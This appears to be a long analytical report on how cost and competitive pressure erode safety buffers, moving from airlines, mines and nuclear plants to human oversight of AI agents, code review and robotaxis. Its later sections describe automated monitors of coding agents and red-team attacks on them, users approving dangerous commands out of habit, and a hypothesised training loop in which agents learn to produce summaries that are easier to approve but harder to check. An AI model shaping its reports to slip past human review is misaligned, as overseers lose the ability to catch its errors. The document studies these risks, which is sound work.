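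The US government stopped controlling airline fares and routes after 1978, and Rose's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards. She did not treat this as settling whether deregulation affected safety, because that would require an estimate of how much deregulation changed profits.

A later study by Peter Madsen, covering 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, found a different pattern. According to an account published by Brigham Young University, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results were above or below its profit goal.

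One explanation is that small savings are enough for an airline just short of its goal to reach it, but not for one far below, and an airline far above the goal doesn't need them. Madsen doubted that managers consciously decide to cut safety to hit a target. His doubt fits Rasmussen's account of drift, but his results conflict with Rose's finding for airlines in serious financial trouble. They could both be right, since Rose measured the level of profits and Madsen measured the distance from a goal, but the effect of large losses on airline safety is less certain than Rose's study alone would suggest.

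### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Workplace injuries can be studied in much larger numbers than air accidents because they are more common. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them. The records covered 2002 to 2009 and gave 43,721 yearly observations, with many workplaces appearing only once.

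When a firm's debt was one standard deviation higher (22% of its assets), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year. A workplace of average size and risk had about 15 injuries a year, so the increase is a little less than one injury. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that these effects are larger than existing estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a penalty reduces injuries.

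Injuries were related to the firm's debt in the two previous years but not to its debt in later years. This makes it unlikely that injuries were causing the debt. But something else, such as worsening management, could have caused both.

Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 the United States briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for those that had such profits. When lenders pulled back in 2007 and 2008, firms whose debts happened to fall due then lost cash. And when the price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, oil companies had more money to spend on workplaces in their non-oil businesses.

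In all three cases, injuries fell where firms gained cash and rose where they lost it, compared with similar workplaces that the event did not affect. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The events changed cash flow by much less than one standard deviation. The tax change and the credit squeeze each altered injury rates by only 2–3%, and the larger estimates assume that the effect grows in proportion to the cash.

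Each test also has a weakness. The oil comparison covered only 19 companies with 150 workplaces. In the credit squeeze test, the two groups of workplaces had different injury trends before the squeeze. The evidence is persuasive mainly because the results from three unrelated events agree, and any other explanation would have to fit all three.

Filer and Golbe had earlier found the opposite, that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the earlier study's sample was small and that it counted violations, not injuries. A firm can reduce training or delay replacing a worn cable without breaking a rule that an inspector would check, so its inspection record could stay clean while its safety gets worse.

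Firms seem to pay for at least part of the harm. Firms with an injury rate one standard deviation higher were worth 6.1% less the following year, which implies a cost of about $99,000 per injury, though Cohn and Wardlaw urge caution about that figure. Limited liability cannot easily explain why firms would cut protection that pays for itself, but a shortage of cash can. Safety spending pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure, so a company that needs money this year may reasonably turn down an investment that would repay it in three.

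Lenders can also push firms to cut costs. When a firm breaks a condition of its loan, called a covenant, its lenders gain a say in how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety gets worse after lenders gain this control, and attributes the change to the cost-cutting they impose. But firms usually break covenants because they are already in trouble, so a study has to separate the effect of the lenders' demands from the effect of those earlier problems.

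Cohn, Wardlaw and a co-author published evidence in 2021 that injury rates fell after private-equity firms bought American companies that had been listed on the stock market. Buyers often finance these takeovers with a lot of debt, which could create the same pressure, but debt is only one influence on safety. A new owner may also bring better management, or free a company from the need to report good profits every quarter.

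### More money can also mean more injuries

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines how safety in American metal mines changed with world metal prices, which no single mine controls. When prices rose, injury rates rose substantially and mines broke more safety rules. If lack of money were the whole problem, higher prices would have made the mines safer.

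Higher metal prices make it more expensive to stop work. Suppose a mine produces ten tonnes of metal an hour and must stop for an hour to inspect its equipment. At $5,000 a tonne the inspection delays $50,000 of sales, and at $8,000 a tonne it delays $80,000. The inspection protects workers just as much at either price, but managers are more tempted to skip it at the higher price.

Charles and colleagues also looked at price changes that gave a mine more cash without making its work more valuable. Those changes reduced injuries, as Cohn and Wardlaw's results would predict. A boom therefore has two opposite effects on injuries, and in metal mining the cost of stopping work outweighed the benefit of extra cash.

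A firm with thin profits may be unable to pay for a buffer, while a firm with high profits may be unwilling to spend time on one. The pressure to save time especially threatens buffers such as inspections and pauses for repair, and a study that measured only profits would miss it.

### Nuclear plants under competitive owners

From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's nuclear reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. Before that, regulators had generally set prices that let the utilities recover their costs. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used the sales to test whether competition had made the plants less safe, as some policymakers had feared.

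Hausman's method compares changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that stayed with regulated utilities. Suppose that unplanned shutdowns fell from ten a year to six in the first group and from ten to eight in the second. National trends, such as better equipment, would explain a fall of two, so the estimated effect of the sale would be the remaining two. She also adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology.

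Hausman found no decline in safety after the sales, and some signs of improvement. There were fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers received less radiation. All of these are rare or small, so the estimates are imprecise. Yet output at the reactors also rose, by 10 percentage points according to work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that she cites. The higher output could have exposed the reactors to more unsafe events.

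Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the unplanned emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that safety got worse, so the dispute is about whether it improved. But an effect indistinguishable from zero does not rule out a small harm, especially when the events are rare.

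### Why the nuclear result differs

Hausman's main explanation is the cost of an outage. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so it earns a large profit on each hour of operation. If a 1,000 MW reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, each day offline costs its owner $720,000, and a month costs about $22 million. A regulated utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose. Competition therefore gave owners a stronger reason to maintain the equipment well, and much of that maintenance also prevents dangerous events.

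The effect of competition on safety seems to depend on whether doing safety work or neglecting it costs the firm more in lost production. In a metal mine, higher prices encouraged managers to skip safety work because it interrupted production, but neglecting that work in a nuclear plant can itself interrupt production for weeks.

Hausman stresses that this calculation depends on regulation, since owners fear a safety problem partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant it considers unsafe. The reforms removed price controls but left safety rules in place, so utilities and their successors faced the same safety rules. Her study therefore tests competition under strong safety regulation, and she warns that the result might not hold if regulation weakened.

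Some separate evidence suggests that regulation matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors with longer reviews before their operating licence later reported fewer safety events. The result held after many controls, but it is still a correlation. Reactors with longer reviews may have differed in ways the controls didn't capture, and their owners may have learned from the scrutiny or used the wait to finish their plants more carefully.

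Selection could also explain part of the result. Utilities may have sold their worst-run reactors, which had the most room to improve and might have improved under any owner, or buyers may have wanted only the best reactors, which would have looked safe anyway. Comparing each plant with itself over time removes fixed differences in quality, but it doesn't account for a tendency of bad plants to recover. The sales followed state decisions to open electricity markets, so utilities were less free to choose, but the choice still wasn't random. The sales also concentrated reactors in fewer companies, whose experience with many plants may account for some of the gain.

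Regulation and the cost of outages probably explain more of the difference than selection does. Both can explain the absence of harm, which is the firmer result, while selection mainly casts doubt on the improvement. Results from other countries suggest that ownership matters less than how a plant is run and supervised. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites Indian states that handed their coal plants to independent but still publicly owned companies, after which forced outages fell by 25%. For nuclear reactors worldwide, Benson finds that the effects of restructuring on reliability vary widely by country.

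The nuclear result is less reassuring than it first appears, because the plants Hausman studied were very profitable once built. She could not test what happens to a reactor that barely covers its costs. She expects that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs, because it would have little future profit to protect. Rose's results for smaller airlines suggest that this concern is reasonable.

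The other limit is that the data are too sparse to measure the risk of a catastrophe, since even a doubled risk would probably not show up in a decade of records. Hausman therefore had to assume that fires and unplanned shutdowns rise and fall with that risk. Owners lose money from fires and shutdowns, but limited liability would spare them part of the cost of a catastrophe, so their incentive to prevent one could be much weaker.

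### How people judge a lucky escape

A manager who has seen nothing go wrong may cut a buffer even without financial pressure. Researchers can test this directly by giving people identical information and changing only how an earlier risk turned out.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to mission success, a near-miss in which luck prevented failure, or mission failure. Participants rated the manager with the near-miss about the same as the successful one, and much better than the one whose mission failed. An organisation that judges its managers this way will reward risky decisions until one of them leads to failure.

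Dillon and Tinsley's experiments tested what people do after a near miss. Everyone read the same data on how often a hazard had caused failure, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

Some of this could be reasonable, since surviving a hazard is weak evidence that it is less dangerous. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish between the risk people would calculate from such evidence and the risk they feel. They concluded that near misses made participants feel safer without necessarily changing the probability of failure they would state if asked. If that is right, showing managers more accurate statistics may not change their choices.

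People can also react to a near miss by becoming more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people prepared more when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, but underestimated the danger and prepared less when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and across different levels of experience with the hazard.

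The ferry company in the Zeebrugge disaster could have described its earlier sailings with open doors in two ways. "The ship arrived safely" suggests that open doors are survivable, while "only her low speed kept the water out" is a warning. To keep people careful, an organisation therefore has to record what would have happened with slightly worse luck, as well as count its near misses.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the choices were hypothetical. Participants made them once, within minutes of reading about the earlier event. Real managers answer to colleagues, regulators and insurers, who may notice a risk that the manager has stopped feeling. But managers also have deadlines and budgets, which could make them more willing to treat a lucky escape as proof that a shortcut works.

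A near miss also contains a warning, while an uneventful period may contain none. If people relax even after an event that should alarm them, they will probably relax when nothing alarming happens, but these experiments did not test that.

### How drug companies forget

Evidence from companies comes closer to showing the effect of time. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied pharmaceutical companies to find out why organisations that have learned to be careful later become less careful again. They argue that a serious error pushes a company toward safety and away from other goals, such as efficiency and innovation, and that as time passes, those goals regain attention and the company drifts back toward its earlier behaviour, until another serious error restarts the cycle.

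This differs from the earlier view, described in University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), that organisations either learn or fail to learn. It also explains why a lesson can disappear even when nobody rejects it. A drug company can have a researcher spend a month either checking an existing product for side effects or developing a new one. Checking seems more urgent after a scandal, but development seems more urgent after several years without one.

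Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* lists several ways in which companies forget safety lessons. Experienced employees leave, leaders change, departments reorganise, and long periods without an incident make people complacent. Only complacency results from the lack of incidents. The other changes would happen anyway, so a company could forget even if every remaining employee stayed as cautious as before. Written procedures should help with turnover, but they will do less to prevent complacency.

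Swinging back can be reasonable. Polidoro points out that neither goal is necessarily better and that companies have to compromise between them. A company that stopped nearly all new work after an error could sensibly relax later. The danger is that it relaxes because people have forgotten the error, whether or not the hazard has changed.

Companies that have serious errors also tend to look better afterwards because their luck improves. Suppose that 100 equally careful companies each have a 10% chance of a serious error in any year. About ten will have one this year, and only about one of those ten will have another next year. When one of the others has its next error, it could look as if the company had learned and then forgotten, although its care never changed. To show a real cycle, researchers need evidence that a company's behaviour changed as well as its error count. But even with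 that evidence, a study of one industry cannot establish how quickly others forget. Drug companies are closely regulated and spend years developing each product, so the timing could be quite different in a firm that releases something new every few months.

### Which links have direct evidence

Rose, and Cohn and Wardlaw, measured financial conditions and accidents or injuries, but the buffers that might link them remain mostly unobserved. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies generally do not track what they spend on safety. Injuries could rise because of thinner maintenance, but also because of faster work or less experienced staff. Charles and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they also found more violations of safety rules when metal prices rose. Otherwise, the claim that financial pressure causes harm by removing slack is an inference, though a plausible one.

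Evidence about low profits, high debt and demanding lenders is only indirect evidence about competition, because a recession or a bad investment can also cause them. The two studies of markets that governments opened to competition, Rose's on airlines and Hausman's on reactors, found no overall rise in danger. Both industries had strong safety regulators, and an accident could cost a company a great deal of business. These results do not support a general rule that competition makes operations less safe, but they are consistent with a narrower claim that it does so when regulation is weak and most of the cost of an accident falls on other people.

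The studies are also poorly suited to detecting a slow decline across a whole industry. Rose compared airlines after allowing for changes common to all of them in a given year, and Cohn and Wardlaw did the same for each industry. If every firm trimmed its safety margins by 2% a year, these comparisons would miss the decline because it would not create differences between firms. Rose's separate estimates for each year could show it, but better aircraft made flying much safer over the same period and could have hidden a gradual loss of slack.

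The effect of past outcomes on choices has stronger support, because the experiments changed only what people knew about earlier luck. It remains to be shown that the effect carries over from one person's choice to an organisation's decision to cut a buffer. None of these studies combined the two pressures by testing whether people with tight budgets relax faster after a quiet period than people with money to spare. That combination is central to the argument that competition and a clean record reduce buffers, and for now the evidence for it comes mainly from case histories such as the jackscrew case.

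## Human checks on AI systems in everyday use

People who supervise AI systems at work often have little time and a long run of good results behind them. The studies of accidents and near misses did not test that combination. Supervisors' checks rely mostly on human attention and on delaying the work while someone looks, and companies buy AI largely to reduce both. A pause for human approval becomes more expensive as the AI system it holds up gets faster, just as inspections in the metal mines became more expensive when prices rose.

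Suppose a reviewer at a software company takes 24 minutes to check each change to a program, so she can check 20 in an eight-hour day. She receives 16 a day, which keeps her busy 80% of the time and leaves her time to catch up after a bad day. The programmers then start using AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and the number of changes doubles to 32 a day. Her backlog grows by 12 changes a day and reaches 240 after 20 working days, which is 12 days' work.

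The company can hire a second reviewer, and both will then be busy 80% of the time. It can let twelve changes a day through unread. Or the reviewer can spend 12 minutes on each change, which also brings her back to 80%. A second reviewer's salary appears in the budget, and a log may show the unread changes. But a reviewer who reads in half the time looks twice as productive in the figures.

### Twice as much code to review

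Programmers submit a change as a *pull request*, and colleagues usually review it before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

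The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | April 2026 |
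|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers did at least as much as before, but the number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. As in the hospital that took more patients with the same beds, the buffer covered a smaller share of the load because the load had grown.

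Delays followed the same course. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish, but this threshold later fell. For changes that a person commented on, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company caught up by having more changes bypass its reviewers.

Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and after merging an AI-written change, programmers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out harm because these measures miss security holes, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Programmers may also have used AI for the safer changes.

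The result fits two explanations. Much of the old reviewing may have caught little, in which case the company cut waste. Or review may have mainly stopped rare, serious faults, and less than a year without a visible problem would reveal little about those. The officer's target could not show which explanation was right, because it counted merged changes regardless of how carefully anyone had read them.

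This company had an unlimited budget for AI tools and managers who were keen on them, so it probably moved faster than most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller shift across the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, a rate that had held steady since early 2024, before agents were in use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people accounted for it.

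Some of those people run fleets of agents, and colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes. The rate for this group was already about 50% in early 2024, so part of the gap between them and everyone else predates the agents. Their review rate is still worth watching in case more programmers start working this way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one way such systems fail. In queueing terms, the reviewer's utilisation has passed 1, meaning that work arrives faster than the reviewer can handle it.

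Reviewers describe the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads. They said they had more code to review than they could handle, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. They also found AI review useful, for example in understanding a change or deciding which changes needed the most attention. One company, StrongDM, has gone further and instructs its agents that people must not review code.

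In open-source projects, AI often saves time for contributors but creates work for reviewers. A newcomer can produce a change with AI in minutes, while a volunteer may need an hour to discover that it doesn't work. Contributors have little incentive to consider that hour, just as a factory has little incentive to consider the damage it does to its neighbours. In a survey of developers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported more pull requests to review and a problem with low-effort AI submissions from newcomers.

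### Approving an agent's actions

Reviewers see code after an agent has written it, but another check happens before the agent acts. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Originally, its default was to ask the user before doing either, so the user could refuse, for example, a command that would delete the wrong files.

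According to Anthropic, people use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week and may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Reading 100 prompts carefully, at 30 seconds each, would take 50 minutes, and many users have found ways to avoid this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in data Anthropic published in early 2026, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

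Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but most interruptions seem to have had little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, at 17%. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so some of them may have trusted it more from the start.

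By August 2026 the prompts were stopping very few actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. About half of command-line users had written standing rules that approved some commands in advance, often so broad that they covered almost anything. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This is one of the few measurements of how fast the kind of drift that Rasmussen described happens. The rate is high, but it cannot continue for long because the share is already about half.

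A 97% approval rate does not prove that users had stopped reading, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling the testers what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

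The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. Anthropic made this check, called auto mode, the default on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its other apps.

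Auto mode uses a separate AI model to judge actions that could do damage. The model receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

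### A stripped buffer or a better one

The figures can support the view that a safety buffer eroded as this literature predicts. Users stopped reading the prompts, then wrote rules to avoid them, and then Anthropic removed them for most people. The savings were immediate. People using auto mode on team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, and Anthropic gains when customers can leave its agent running for hours. The extra pull requests go to human reviewers, who are already short of time.

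The other view is that an automated check that costs less and catches more replaced a human check that had stopped working. For routine prompts, the evidence favours this view. The testers let 910 dangerous commands through and the automated check let through 116, so agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode for more to get through. Keeping a person behind the automated check would have helped little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, compared with about 16 if the two checks had failed independently.

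Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the product, which is a reason to be cautious about the size of the gap. The testers were also not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, whereas a programmer who could wipe out an employer's database would probably check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and indifference alone does not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within a session.

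Data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and people may choose manual approval because their work is riskier, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

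The comparison also shows the human check at its worst. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Some of these rejections must have been matters of taste, but they show that people will read and push back when they are asked rarely and about something they care about. A product that asked less often, and only about serious actions, might have kept more of their attention. The low catch rate is therefore partly due to how the company designed the buffer.

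Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, made more modest claims about what auto mode could replace. Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. It recommended auto mode for people who would otherwise turn the checks off, and for tasks where careful approval is not worth the trouble. By August, auto mode was the default for everyone on the affected plans who had not chosen another setting. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they now have to remember to do so.

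An automated check can also lose some of its safety margin to convenience. The first stage of auto mode, a fast filter, missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions on its own but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged, which cuts the harmless blocks to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. This may well be the right balance, because users who face constant interruptions will switch the check off. But the same trade between protection and annoyance that weakened the human check now takes place inside a setting that users don't see.

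The same model also checks everyone's work, so a blind spot in it affects all users at once, much as a hard freeze disables many power plants together. Human reviewers are worse on average but fail in more varied ways. An engineer who finds a blind spot in the model can fix it for everybody, which isn't possible with lapses in attention among a million tired users. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

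In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach any data or tools that could cause harm. This limit works whether or not anyone is paying attention, but it takes effort to set up. Anthropic describes this kind of isolation as safe but demanding to maintain, so people will be tempted to skip this buffer too.

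### From two safety drivers to none

Companies that test self-driving cars have gone through a similar sequence, starting with a person whose only job was to watch. Uber's self-driving division first put two people in each test car, one behind the wheel, ready to take over, and one to record what the system did. In September and October 2017 the company merged the two jobs. It told investigators that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more test cars, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

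On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona, traveling at about 45 miles an hour. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had blocked emergency braking in such situations and relied on the operator to act. The operator had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the car hit and killed the woman.

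Uber had removed or weakened several protections, including the second operator. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking, because the Volvo radar interfered with Uber's own. Supervisors could check on operators through a camera in the cabin, but Uber said they did so infrequently and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

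Uber also relied on operators to report one another, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. With only one person in the car, nobody could report phone use, so cutting the second operator also weakened the rule on phones. A second operator would very likely have objected to a colleague watching a television show, though he or she might also have been looking down at the laptop.

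The NTSB attributes the operator's long distraction to *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. She had a clear view of the pedestrian throughout, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The testers who approved dangerous commands after 50 harmless ones were in a similar position, except that she had to notice the danger without a prompt.

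Robotaxi companies have since removed the remaining person from the car. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's count of about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. By March 2026, passengers in more than 20 cities could pay for a ride with no safety driver. People still clean, maintain and support the cars, but no employee watches the road from inside.

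Some supervision has moved to remote centres. In February 2026 Waymo's *Advice, not control* reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provides more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, and less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride. Agents answer questions when a car cannot decide what to do. Waymo told Congress that they had never driven its cars remotely on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some staff can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour.

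Uber's system, by contrast, depended on its operator to brake, so cutting part of the supervision removed protection that no other part of the car could provide. Waymo's remote agents give advice, and the car has to handle sudden danger alone. Removing a person takes away less protection when the system does not rely on that person in an emergency. Crash rates, rather than staffing figures, would show whether Waymo's arrangement is safer than a car with a watchful driver.

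Seventy remote agents are enough only if cars ask for help at different times. If a storm or a power cut made one car in ten ask at once, 70 people would receive 300 requests. An average of 43 cars per agent is too little information to judge whether a company keeps enough spare staff for such a moment.

Outsiders know little about how companies staff remote help for self-driving cars. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, questioned seven companies in early 2026, and Senator Markey's office (2026) described inconsistent safety practices and a lack of transparency. His report argues that a car with nobody aboard needs much stricter standards for remote help than one with a safety driver. Few rules exist, and Florida was the only state that required remote operators to be in the United States, according to Senator Markey's office. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight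 of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo was the only company using overseas staff, with about half of its agents in the Philippines. Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. A company that doubled the number of cars per agent would have no obvious duty to disclose it.

### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human checks on AI agents get worse with use. Users have to pursue a task and supervise the agent at the same time, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Because most decisions are routine, people start approving them quickly and out of habit, and find it hard to switch to slow, careful thinking for the rare decision that needs it.

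Skill then declines too. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is less prepared to take over when it fails. By this argument, a programmer who stops writing code will gradually become worse at spotting faults in an agent's code.

Finally, developers often use people's approval as a signal of good work when they train and evaluate AI systems. Suppose an agent can describe a plan in a short, confident summary that users approve in ten seconds, or in a longer one that mentions doubts and leads some users to refuse. Training on approvals would favour the short summary, so future versions would be easier to approve and harder to check, even though no developer intended this.

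Support for these claims is uneven. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session and the silent approvals at the software company that He and colleagues studied both fit the claim about fatigue well. The claim about lost skill is plausible, but it rests partly on studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with AI, and on people's own reports. The two problems need different remedies because a break helps a tired reviewer but does not restore lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

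Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while the work is under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong and can increase unwarranted trust in the system.

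They also reject the idea that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want, because nobody has demonstrated such systems, and agents will always meet situations where users' needs conflict. But they do not answer the strongest reply to their argument, that automated checks may oversee agents better than users do. Breaks, training and better interfaces would probably raise users' catch rate from 13.6%, but it is unlikely to reach 89%. If the aim is to stop dangerous commands, money may be better spent on the automated check.

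That reply is persuasive for recognising danger but weaker for judging permission. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode had missed, it found that the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite its history. Users know what they meant, so it would be sensible to leave routine screening to the automated check and ask the user a few clear questions about intent. This is close to some of Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals, such as reserving human attention for decisions that need it.

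Most of their other remedies take time. They want people to record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks and practise regularly without AI. A reviewer who works unaided one day a week has a fifth less time for checking. These measures are slack, and a company under pressure to ship more code has the same reason to cut them as it had to cut the reviews. They also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

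Planting known errors takes less time. If one prompt in 50 were a harmless fake, a user who sees 100 a day would spend about a minute a day on the two fakes, and the company would learn what share of dangerous commands its staff catch. Anthropic's study did this once, with 1,053 testers. Doing it continuously would let the company see when attention declines, and the company could test the automated check with the same fakes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, that managers could use the results to judge employees, and that people may learn to score well on the fakes without reading the other prompts more carefully.

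## Safety buffers at AI developers and in AI law

The approval prompts in a coding agent protect people who already use a released model. Developers can also hold back a dangerous model before release by taking time to test it and keeping written promises not to proceed without safeguards. Lawmakers can require every developer to do the same. Each of these buffers slows a developer down, which matters most when its rivals keep working.

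### Time for testing

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it behaves as they intended. This lets them find dangers before the public is exposed to them, but they earn nothing from a finished model until they release it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing its models, citing eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that testers now had days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The word "reckless" came from a current tester. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3 and reports that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with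 Meta, Google and xAI.

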